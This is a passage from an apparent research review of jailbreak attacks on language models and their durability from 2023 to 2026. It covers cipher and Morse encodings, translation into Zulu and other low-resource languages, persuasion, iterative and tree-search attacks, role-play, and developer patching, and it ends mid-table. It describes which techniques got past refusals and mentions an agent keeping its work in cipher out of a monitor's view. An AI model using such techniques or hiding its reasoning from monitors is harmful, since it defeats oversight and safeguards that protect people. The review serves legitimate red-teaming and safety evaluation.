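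Transformation jailbreaks may still reduce performance on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models which translate a cipher accurately still struggle to reason in it. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology tasks under nine jailbreaks to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. The agent ran on a variant of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse. At first it decoded its instructions once and did the rest in plain text, where a monitor could have caught it. When they made it try to keep working in cipher, performance fell by an average of 40% across the nine jailbreaks.

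Morse code barely affects the stronger models' performance on a single question, but it lowered the agent's score by 61%. ROT13, another simple and well-known cipher, lowered it by only 2%. The agent also kept reverting to plain text, and between 28% and 77% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher. These results therefore do not show what would happen if an attacker could keep the whole task hidden.

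## What happened to translation into other languages?

A request in Zulu, like one in Morse code, works as a jailbreak only if the model can read it and doesn't refuse. In 2023, GPT-4 understood and answered about half of the harmful requests that researchers sent it in Zulu. Later work cast doubt on how useful those answers were, and there is little evidence on whether newer commercial models resist the attack.

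### The 2023 studies

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at temperature zero. They grouped the languages by how much data is available in each. They counted a reply as a success if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, and as unclear if it was nonsense or if it neither helped nor refused.

| Language | Data available | Success | Refusal | Unclear |
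|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Medium | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Medium | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
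| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English, untranslated | High | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Translation into at least one of the four low-resource languages succeeded on 79.0% of the requests, compared with 21.9% for the four medium-resource languages and 11.0% for the four high-resource ones.

The same study also re-tested Base64, which had worked on about a third of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4 earlier that year. GPT-4 now refused 99.6% of the Base64 requests. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had acted against the attack, though any such fix did not stop translation into Zulu. Chu and colleagues later had more success with Base64 on the same snapshot, but their requests were milder.

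In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were also concerned about ordinary users. Someone who asks a harmful question in Bengali because they speak Bengali may get an answer that an English speaker would not, without trying to jailbreak the model. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The researchers classed a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages used for pretraining. Google Translate put the replies into English, and GPT-4 then judged them. In a pilot test, GPT-4's verdicts agreed closely with those of human labellers.

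In English, the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 0.6% and 1.0% of the requests, respectively. These rates averaged 4.3% and 3.6% across the three high-resource languages, and 14.9% and 10.2% across the three low-resource ones.

Bengali translations succeeded against GPT-4 at almost the same rate in both studies (13.3% and 12.7%), although the teams used different requests, translators and judges. Deng and colleagues' overall success rate was lower, at 22.9% for three low-resource languages together. Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of languages. Deng and colleagues did not test Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and their low-resource group includes Bengali, which Yong and colleagues classed as medium-resource.

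### Why languages with little data worked better

Both teams attribute the pattern to safety training that concentrates on English. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so neither team could count the refusals it contains in each language, and both used the overall amount of text in a language as a substitute. This is imperfect because, for example, Yong and colleagues classify Hindi as having more data than Ukrainian, yet GPT-4 answered more harmful requests in Hindi.

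The unclear replies help to separate poor reading from weak refusal training. If GPT-4 had simply been worse at reading scarce languages, refusals would have given way to unclear replies. Many gave way to harmful answers instead. If we leave out the unclear replies, GPT-4 complied with

53.1 ÷ (53.1 + 17.1) ≈ 76%

of the Zulu requests, compared with 14% of the Bengali ones and under 1% of the Italian ones.

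By this measure, GPT-4 was most vulnerable in Hmong, where it complied with 86% of the requests it understood. Hmong's overall success rate was much lower than Zulu's only because two thirds of the replies were unclear. The attack therefore worked best in languages that GPT-4 had seen enough of to understand but had seldom learned to refuse requests in. As with ciphers, a successor could be more vulnerable simply because it reads these languages better. Its ASR in Hmong might approach 86% if the requests that GPT-4 misunderstood were otherwise like the ones it understood.

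Deng and colleagues tested the explanation by supplying some of the missing data. They had GPT-3.5 write 50 examples in English, 30% of them about unsafe requests and the rest about ordinary ones, and translate them into the nine other languages. After fine-tuning on all 500 examples, GPT-3.5's average rate of unsafe replies in those nine languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. They also report that SeaLLM-v2, an open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in those languages.

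This is good evidence that a developer can reduce the weakness with fairly little data. It doesn't show whether training in nine languages would protect the model in a tenth, because the researchers tested the fine-tuned model only in languages it had trained on. Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages in 2023, according to Yong and colleagues. As the share of unsafe examples in the training data rose, GPT-3.5 became safer but less accurate on ordinary questions, possibly because most of the example refusals were short and explained little.

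### One language or a choice of several

An attacker can try another language whenever one fails. If the four low-resource languages in Yong and colleagues' test had succeeded independently of one another, at least one would have worked on

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 84%

of the requests. The measured 79.0% is close to that, so the languages often failed on different requests, and switching language was almost as good as a fresh, independent try. A re-test that uses only Zulu should be compared with the 53.1%, because a fall from 79% to 53% could come entirely from dropping the other three languages.

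In Deng and colleagues' study, attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could use several languages. Requests in Bengali alone got unsafe replies 28.3% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 12.7% from GPT-4. When the attacker could use any of the nine languages, the rates were 44.8% and 27.3%.

Neither comparison includes a control in which the English requests get the same number of tries, each worded differently. Translation changes the wording as well as the language, and Takemoto found that rewording in English alone got most questions past GPT-3.5. Part of the benefit of adding languages may therefore come from trying more wordings.

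The quality of the translation seems to matter less. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with Google Translate's, the average rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 10.2% to 11.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A later team could therefore use machine translation in a regenerated re-test with little effect on the results, at least for languages like these nine.

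### Were the answers any use?

Yong and colleagues illustrated their attack with a request for bomb-making instructions in Scots Gaelic and printed the beginning of GPT-4's reply, which appeared to comply. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark. They sent the translated request to the same GPT-4 snapshot at temperature zero and printed three full replies, because the output still varied from run to run.

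All three replies began much like the original, and none was a refusal. But they contained no useful information about explosives, only vague advice such as to plan the project, gather materials and test the result. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 gave similar replies. Souly and colleagues concluded that the published example looked dangerous only because it was cut short, and that a model can comply without giving useful help.

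Three replies to one request are too few to tell how many of the other successes in Scots Gaelic were equally empty. Yong and colleagues said that many of GPT-4's replies were coherent, on topic and harmful. They also noticed that its replies to an English role-play prompt were more detailed, and suggested that GPT-4 writes better in languages with more data. The replication does not contradict their labels, because they labelled replies by whether GPT-4 engaged with the request, and an empty set of instructions meets that standard.

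The StrongREJECT benchmark gives such replies little or no credit. Its score for each reply is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and these ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that complies but gets 2 out of 5 for both qualities scores only 0.25. Yong and colleagues would have counted it as a full success.

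Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks that prevent refusals generally make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model that its developer had trained not to refuse, and to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that had been best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to make the answers worse. This correlation covers many kinds of jailbreak, so it does not measure how much translation itself worsens answers. Translation could plausibly do so by causing misreadings. Yong and colleagues saw GPT-4 misread translated requests, for example by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play.

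### Later tests

In March 2024, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*EasyJailbreak*) re-ran Deng and colleagues' attack on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The attack succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 and on 63% of those to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. It succeeded on only 2% and 0% of requests to the two Llama 2 models, but on 94% to 100% of those to each of the other six open models.

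The 63% for GPT-4 is more than twice the 27.3% that Deng and colleagues got with nine languages. Both teams tested the same snapshot, so the difference must come mainly from the test. The judge is one possible cause. When Zhou and colleagues checked it against 400 responses labelled by people, it wrongly passed 7.35% of the failures. If an attacker tries nine languages, only one has to pass, and the judge's errors are independent, an attack that never works will have a reported ASR of

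1 − (1 − 0.0735)^9 ≈ 50%

The actual effect was probably smaller for models that refused plainly, because the judge made few such errors on Llama 2. It could have been larger for models that gave vague or confused replies.

Zhou and colleagues also don't report rates for the same requests in English, which matter for models with little refusal training. Deng and colleagues had found that Vicuna, one of the open models with a high ASR, gave unsafe replies to 57.2% of their requests in English. The table below covers the studies that report an English rate, or "baseline". Rates can be compared within a row but not between studies, which used different requests and judges.

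| Study | Model | English | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1% | 35% on average, 79% for any of four |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 15% on average, 35% for any of three |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1% | 10% on average, 23% for any of three |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 44% | 79% for Zulu |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 38% | 76% for Zulu |
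| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% for any of four |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 6% for any of four |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% for any of four |

Chu and colleagues' judge had to reject any reply that only translated or rephrased the question. That should have excluded the most obvious kind of false success, though Huang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the judge still accepted too many replies.

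The figures for Nguyen and colleagues come from their Qwen3 judge, not from the keyword rule, which counted nearly every translation attack as successful. On Vicuna, translation cut the success rate from 24% for requests in English to 6%. With 50 requests, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues had reported 94% for a Vicuna model of the same size two years earlier. People download Vicuna and run it themselves, so a silent update by its developer can't explain the difference. Some of the languages and requests differed, but the use of different judges probably explains much of the gap.

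The attack failed in all 50 attempts on Qwen3 8B, the newest of the three models, which rules out success rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. The researchers read only Vicuna's replies by hand, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 refused the requests or didn't understand them.

There is less evidence about newer commercial models. Translating prompts into Zulu became less effective against GPT-3.5 when OpenAI switched snapshots in February 2024. In the first version of their paper, Souly and colleagues say they chose the June 2023 GPT-4 over its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, because few existing jailbreaks succeeded at all on the newer model. Translation was one of the 27 attacks they collected, so it may have failed too, but in explaining their choice they don't name the few that succeeded.

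Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied multilingual jailbreak prompts on closed models in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that safety training still concentrates on dominant languages and has not kept pace with models' growing multilingual ability. They make this claim to motivate a new multilingual jailbreak detector, and it is not a measured success rate. The places to look for current refusal rates in each language are the system cards that developers publish with new models and the multilingual safety benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, which the tests above do not include.

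### Was the attack patched, or was it overstated?

Translating harmful requests out of English did reduce refusals in 2023. Two teams found that GPT-4 was about 13 times as likely to answer a harmful request in Bengali as in English, and the gap was wider in Zulu. The practical danger was probably overstated, because the most widely cited figure, 79%, counts any reply that engaged with the request. Rescoring Yong and colleagues' original replies with a stricter judge would show how much the danger was overstated.

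It is still unclear whether developers have patched the attack on frontier models. Deng and colleagues showed that a modest amount of training can help. The remark about GPT-4 Turbo and the decline on GPT-3.5 both suggest improvement, but neither gives a success rate for translation on a current model.

The empty replies from 2023 also offer little reassurance about newer models. If GPT-4 gave vague answers in Scots Gaelic because it knew the language poorly, a newer model that knows it better could give useful ones. Newer models have similarly become better at answering questions in Morse code.

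In Nguyen and colleagues' test of small open-weight models, by contrast, translation barely helped attackers against Llama 2 and Qwen3, and it worked less well than English against Vicuna. Llama 2 may have resisted partly because it handles other languages poorly. Deng and colleagues found that it gave the fewest unsafe replies of the open models they tested, but also many more irrelevant or incoherent ones, and that it tended to answer in English. All the open models in these tests have 13 billion parameters or fewer. A larger open model that reads Zulu well could behave more like GPT-4 than like Vicuna, and anyone running it on their own machine can leave out the safeguard classifiers.

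## How do old attacks fare against the models of 2026?

Few researchers have re-tested a published transformation on its own against the models of 2026. Most of the recent evidence comes from studies that run many attacks on the same models, which is useful for comparing kinds of attack but provides less evidence about any one transformation. In the most detailed of these studies, fixed encodings and templates almost never worked on two recent Claude models, but attacks that let another language model rewrite the request freely still worked.

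### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same Claude models

Franco, who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four kinds of attack on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and two of them on the later Fable 5.1. He tested each model with the same 7,826 harmful requests, which covered ten categories from hate speech to computer crime.

Three of the six fixed attacks changed the request itself, by encoding it in Base64, enciphering it or splitting it into pieces. The other three put the request inside a template, which was a set of example exchanges, a DAN-style role-play or an encyclopedia article.

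In the persuasion attack (PAP), an attacker model rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, and is not given the target's reply. Iterative refinement (PAIR) rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Tree search (TAP) writes several prompts at a time, keeps the highest-scoring ones and develops them further, for up to three steps. The table gives the share of attempts that at least four of the five judges confirmed as harmful.

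| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed rules | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The refinement figures are less reliable than the others because they cover only some of the requests, and a different subset for each model.

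The table exaggerates the gap between fixed rules and tree search, because an attempt means something different in each row. With a fixed rule, an attempt is one prompt. With tree search, it is a whole search, which under the usual version of the algorithm can send up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts at Franco's settings. Counting by request is fairer. If all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the six rules together worked on

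80 ÷ 7,826 ≈ 1.0%

of the requests, and on Fable 5 they worked on at most 0.2%. Tree search therefore succeeded on at least eight times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many on Fable 5. That is still a large advantage, though tree search also had more tries.

Much of tree search's advantage seems to come from fresh wording fitted to each request, which was also the strength of Takemoto's rewordings in 2023. Learning from refusals may not be the main reason. Just over half of the tree-search successes that Franco plots for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and in the usual algorithm the attacker writes its first prompts before it has seen any reply. The share is approximate because his counts by step differ somewhat from his confirmed totals.

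The low success rates for fixed rules apply only to the six that Franco tried. He did not test past-tense rewording, ASCII art or translation. He gives no separate rate for each rule, so all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 could have come from one rule, which would then have a success rate of 1.0%. He also gives no rate for the same requests sent unchanged, so some of the 80 might have succeeded without any attack.

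All the rates are lower bounds, since the judges saw only the replies that a scoring model had flagged during the attack. The undercount could be largest for encodings, because a scorer that misread an encoded reply would not have passed it to the judges. But the scorer would have had to miss nearly all the successful replies for the true rate to be as high as the 34% that Wei and colleagues found for Base64 on GPT-4 in 2023.

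### Correcting for unanswered prompts

Fable 5 often returned nothing at all, which lowers its ASR. To allow for this, Franco divided the successes by the number of attempts that drew an answer:

success rate among answered attempts = ASR ÷ share of attempts answered

He reports the corrected rates for each attack. Dividing the ordinary ASR by the corrected rate gives the share answered.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
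|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, share answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search, success among answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, share answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion, success among answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

After the correction, the three models perform similarly against tree search but still differ widely against persuasion. Franco concludes that they differ mainly in how well they resist persuasive framing, and that much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from not replying.

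Anthropic's safeguard classifiers probably caused many of the empty replies. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it gave the classifiers a larger safety margin than on earlier models, so they also block more harmless requests. Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the newer model's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. This fits the rise in answered attempts from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, although Franco could not see why any particular reply was empty.

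The corrected rates are not directly comparable either, because each covers only the attempts that its model answered, and these differ between models. If Fable 5's classifiers blocked the most dangerous prompts, the prompts it answered would be milder than those Opus 4.8 answered. Comparing only the requests that all three models answered would be fairer.

The share of blocked requests can also change while a model's name stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that made Fable 5 hand biology questions to a less capable model about 85% less often. Tests of Fable 5 from before and after the update could give different results on biology.

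### Why did Fable 5.1 do worse than Fable 5?

One-shot persuasion succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answers more often, but that explains very little of the rise. If it had been exactly as hard to persuade as Fable 5 whenever it answered, its ASR would have been

0.80 × 0.69% ≈ 0.6%

instead of 7.6%.

Franco's explanation is that Fable 5.1 complies when a request comes with a plausible professional reason, such as research on coercion or fraud modelling for a compliance team. The results by topic support this. The success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7% for criminal and economic requests, and from 0.6% to 11.3% for ethical and social ones, such as requests for harassment. For cybersecurity requests, it rose only from 0% to 1.2%. A professional-sounding reason may help less there because Anthropic's classifiers screen cyber requests separately.

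In a small sample of the harmful replies that Franco read, about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but gave the harmful content anyway, for example as a list of manipulation tactics to watch out for. A judge shown only the opening would have missed these.

Anthropic's own tests seem to point in the same direction. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models' shared system card, says safety on single-turn requests became slightly worse. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as relatively weak at resisting claims of authorisation the model cannot verify. This is close to the weakness Franco describes, though the commentary reports it for Mythos 5.1.

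The main alternative explanation is a better attacker. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B modified not to refuse, and Fable 5.1 some months later with a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. He gives three reasons why this is unlikely to account for the whole difference:

- A stronger attacker should do better with every kind of attack, but the increase was far larger for persuasion than for tree search.
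- Tree search succeeded on about half as many child-safety requests on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer.
- The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same line of models.

These reasons are weaker than they look. Persuasion gives the attacker one chance, so the quality of its writing should matter more there than in a search that can discard bad prompts. Franco also changed the scoring model that guides the tree search, which could instead explain the fall in child-safety successes. On the same child-safety requests, persuasion's success rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, and the rate for both attacks combined barely changed (5.2% and 5.0%). The old and new attackers may also differ in skill despite their similar size, since Franco replaced the old one because it was no longer the strongest available.

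The choice of judges is a less likely explanation. For the two attacks together, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 whether Franco required one judge to call a reply harmful (9.9% against 4.5%) or all five (4.1% against 0.8%). The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less secure because Fable 5.1 did worse when three or more judges had to agree, but slightly better when one or two were enough.

Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but it is uncertain by how much, and Franco defends only the direction of the change. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model would settle the question, but he has not done this.

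He also did not run the six fixed rules on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's 0.04% may not apply to its successor. Fable 5.1 could refuse Base64 as reliably as Fable 5 does and still be easier to fool with past-tense rewording. Past-tense rewording resembles persuasion because in both, another model rewrites the request in ordinary English.

### Eleven published attacks on Llama and GPT models

Huang and colleagues re-ran 11 published attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. The attacks include past-tense rewording, DAN prompts, requests hidden in program code, layered fiction, prompts filled with harmful examples, conversations that escalate over several turns, and PAIR. For attacks that needed a model to help build prompts, they used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini. A small model trained to imitate JailMeter judged the replies. It matched the human labels on 95% of the 330 replies that had them.

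Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to better safety training.

The way the researchers built the prompts could also have lowered PAIR's success rate. PAIR normally adapts its prompts to the target model, but here it had adapted them to one of the two models used to build them. The researchers then sent the finished prompts to a newer GPT model, so PAIR could not revise them when that model refused. The test therefore shows that saved prompts become less effective, and it probably understates what PAIR would achieve if run afresh on the newer model. Franco's results for tree search, which was run afresh on each target, suggest that the difference can be large.

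However, some small models resisted better than larger ones because they could not follow a long, multi-step attack. An old, complicated attack may therefore succeed more often against a developer's new, larger model unless refusal training also improves.

### Grok and Gemini beside Claude and GPT

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares developers directly. The researchers assembled 67 techniques, including encodings, role-play and false claims of authority. They took most from public sources and developed a few themselves. They usually adapted a public technique instead of copying its prompt, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording. They then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker, without changing any of them in response to the target.

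The requests covered five areas of threat (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), with 72 requests in each. The researchers called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per area, then tried the more successful ones on 24 others, and used the full set only for combinations that passed both rounds.

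| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

These tests took place in June and July 2026. Using FAR.AI's tools, an attacker would spend about $58 to find one universal jailbreak by random search on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the Claude and GPT models, none of 1,000 random combinations was universal, so we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of combinations are.

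A count of zero does not mean that no request ever succeeded. A combination that worked on half of the requests in an area would not count as universal, though it would be very useful to an attacker. The judging made the threshold stricter still. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates held throughout, a combination would have to succeed on a share α of the requests such that

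0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α) = 0.75

which gives α ≈ 98%. The judge missed fewer successes on cyber requests, so the effective threshold was probably lower there. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between developers, since the same judge found hundreds of universal combinations on Grok and Gemini.

Franco found harmful replies from both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but his results are compatible with the leaderboard's. He counted single successes on a much wider range of subjects, and most of those successes came from attacks that rewrite each request separately, which the leaderboard mostly leaves out. On cybersecurity, which both studies cover, his fixed-rule attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and practically never on Fable 5.

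Anthropic makes a similar distinction between subjects. When a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing the model to continue after a refusal is a familiar limitation. In the company's view, a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Many of Franco's successes would not meet that standard. They are still jailbreaks in the ordinary sense, and a bioweapons classifier would not protect someone targeted by fraud or manipulation.

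### Open models that gave fewer unsafe replies under attack

In October 2026, the industry and research consortium MLCommons published results for eight open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each model 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, averaged over the models and the 11 attacks they could score.

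The average conceals a split by size. On the three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters in the benchmark's classification, the attacks raised the unsafe rate by about 21 points. For the overall average to be 7.6 points, the five larger models must have changed by about

(8 × 7.6 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.4 points

each, or practically nothing. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave slightly more, with an increase of 3.3 points.

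This can be reconciled with Huang and colleagues' finding that some small models resisted attacks better, because a small model can resist a complicated attack by failing to follow it and still fall for a simple one. The MLCommons benchmark uses only single-turn attacks, whereas several in Huang and colleagues' collection take many steps or turns. The split could also have causes other than size, since the sample has only three small models. For instance, Qwen 2.5 7B is an older model, and Maple and colleagues had used it to help create one of the attacks, which put it at a disadvantage.

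The falling unsafe rates have several possible explanations. The model may have failed to understand the rewritten request, the judge may have failed to understand an encoded reply, or the model may have recognised the form of the jailbreak and refused for that reason. GPT-3.5 did something similar in November 2023, when it refused a simple sum inside an old role-play prompt. Sending harmless requests through the same attacks would help distinguish these explanations. Small falls could also be due to chance, since the standard error of an 11% rate is about two percentage points with 264 plain requests.

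A lower unsafe rate under these attacks does not mean a model is hard to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests and the sample answers on which they based their scoring guide. The jailbreak may work only with open weights, but the model could clearly give harmful answers.

The differences between kinds of attack are more informative:

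| Kind of attack | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 11.1% |
| Encodings, commands to override the rules, and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| Wrappers, such as a structured format to fill in | 32.8% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |

Encodings therefore added at most about four points over plain requests. Maple and colleagues warn that this may be partly because some models could not decode the request. Role-play was the most successful kind of attack on these open models, though it almost never worked on the Claude models in Franco's test. The two tests used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that an old kind of attack can almost stop working on one developer's models and still work well on those of others.

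The absolute rates are uncertain. On a set of replies labelled by humans, the benchmark's automatic judge wrongly marked 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. At that error rate, even a model that never gave an unsafe reply would have had a reported unsafe rate of about 37.9% in the main test. The reported rates were far lower, so the judge must have made fewer such errors there, probably because plain refusals are easier to recognise than the replies in the labelled set. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results, and small differences between models or kinds of attack deserve little weight.

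### Do newer models always resist better?

The figures that best fit steady improvement come from 0DIN, a company that pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests models against its catalogue of them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 entries in the catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

The fall to 11 is the least reliable result. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing, and Hall calls the figure a minimum. He does not say how many entries the catalogue holds, how many times 0DIN tried each one or how it judged the replies. The shortened test does not affect the drop from 130 to 91, and the direction agrees with Franco's finding that Fable 5 resisted better than Opus 4.8.

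Fewer catalogued jailbreaks tend to work on new models, even if the models' refusal training is no better. Catalogued prompts were included because they worked on some earlier model, and a prompt that works on one model often fails on another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured this with 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model, and 215 (6.7%) worked at most 10% of the time on every model. A prompt that was reliable on one model was less likely to be reliable on another if the two had different base models. A new model can therefore resist many old prompts while remaining just as vulnerable to new ones.

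Two recent models also did worse than their predecessors. Fable 5.1 appears easier to persuade than Fable 5. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in each of the other four areas, and more in total under random search. In both cases, the average obscures improvement on some subjects and decline on others, so testing one version is a poor substitute for testing the next.

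Attacks that generate new wording for each request survive model updates best. Without a human expert, tree search still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests to the three Claude models, including the newest. Role-play and structured templates still work on some open models, and combinations of mostly published techniques still worked reliably on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simple encodings used alone have done worst. They almost never succeeded on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they worked little better than a plain request on the open models.

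This evidence is only indirect for several of the best-known transformations. Past-tense rewording appears by name only in Huang and colleagues' re-run, which covers no Claude, Gemini or Grok model. None of these studies tests attacks on GPT-6 Astra Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, all of which Franco used as judges.

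## What do the re-tests reveal about how developers patch?

When an old attack fails on a new model, the tester sees a refusal, an empty reply or a useless answer, but not what the developer changed. At least five kinds of change can lower an attack success rate (ASR), and they differ greatly in how well they protect against the next attack. Sending other prompts alongside the old ones helps testers tell these changes apart.

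### Five possible causes

The narrowest patch blocks known prompts, for example with a filter that checks incoming text against a list. A developer can also train the model on examples of the attack to refuse harmful requests written that way. Safeguard classifiers leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs or outputs. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains a model to reason about the company's safety policies before it answers, which should help whatever form the request takes. A model's refusals may also generalise better, so that even attacks its developer never saw stop working.

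The table shows what a re-test should find if each cause acts alone.

| Cause | Variants of the attack | Harmless content in the same form | Model alone, compared with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known prompts | Reworded prompts still work | Refused if it sits inside a known text | Only the product resists |
| Training on examples of the attack | New prompts made by the same rule fail, but other rules still work | May be refused, unless the training included harmless examples | Both resist |
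| Safeguard classifiers | Fail if the classifier can recognise the harm | Mostly answered, with some false alarms on sensitive subjects | Only the product resists |
| Reasoning about policy | Many different rules become less effective together | Answered | Both resist |
| Broader generalisation | Even rules invented after the model's training fail | Answered | Both resist |

Reasoning about policy and broader generalisation are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs, and the first may lead to the second. A tester could run the same model with more and with less reasoning. If its resistance to jailbreaks drops sharply with less reasoning, the reasoning probably matters.

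A classifier can block only requests it can decipher, and o1's input filters let through most past-tense requests even in ordinary English. So a classifier may have caused the original decline in an attack's success even if variants of the attack still work.

Real cases rarely match a single row. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 refused to do a harmless sum when it was placed inside old role-play prompts, which is consistent with OpenAI having blocked known text, but it also resisted many reworded versions. With encoded prompts, the model may also have failed to understand the request, in which case it would answer harmless encoded requests with nonsense instead of refusing them.

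### A patch made under controlled conditions

The clearest evidence about any one cause comes from an experiment in which the researchers patched a model themselves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed between runs.

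They then attacked the fine-tuned models with 50 other harmful requests, allowing 20 rewordings of each. They measured overrefusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics. The number of ordinary conversations in the table can be calculated from the percentages.

| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations | ASR, GPT-4 judge | ASR, Llama-3 judge | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
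| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 47% | 3% |
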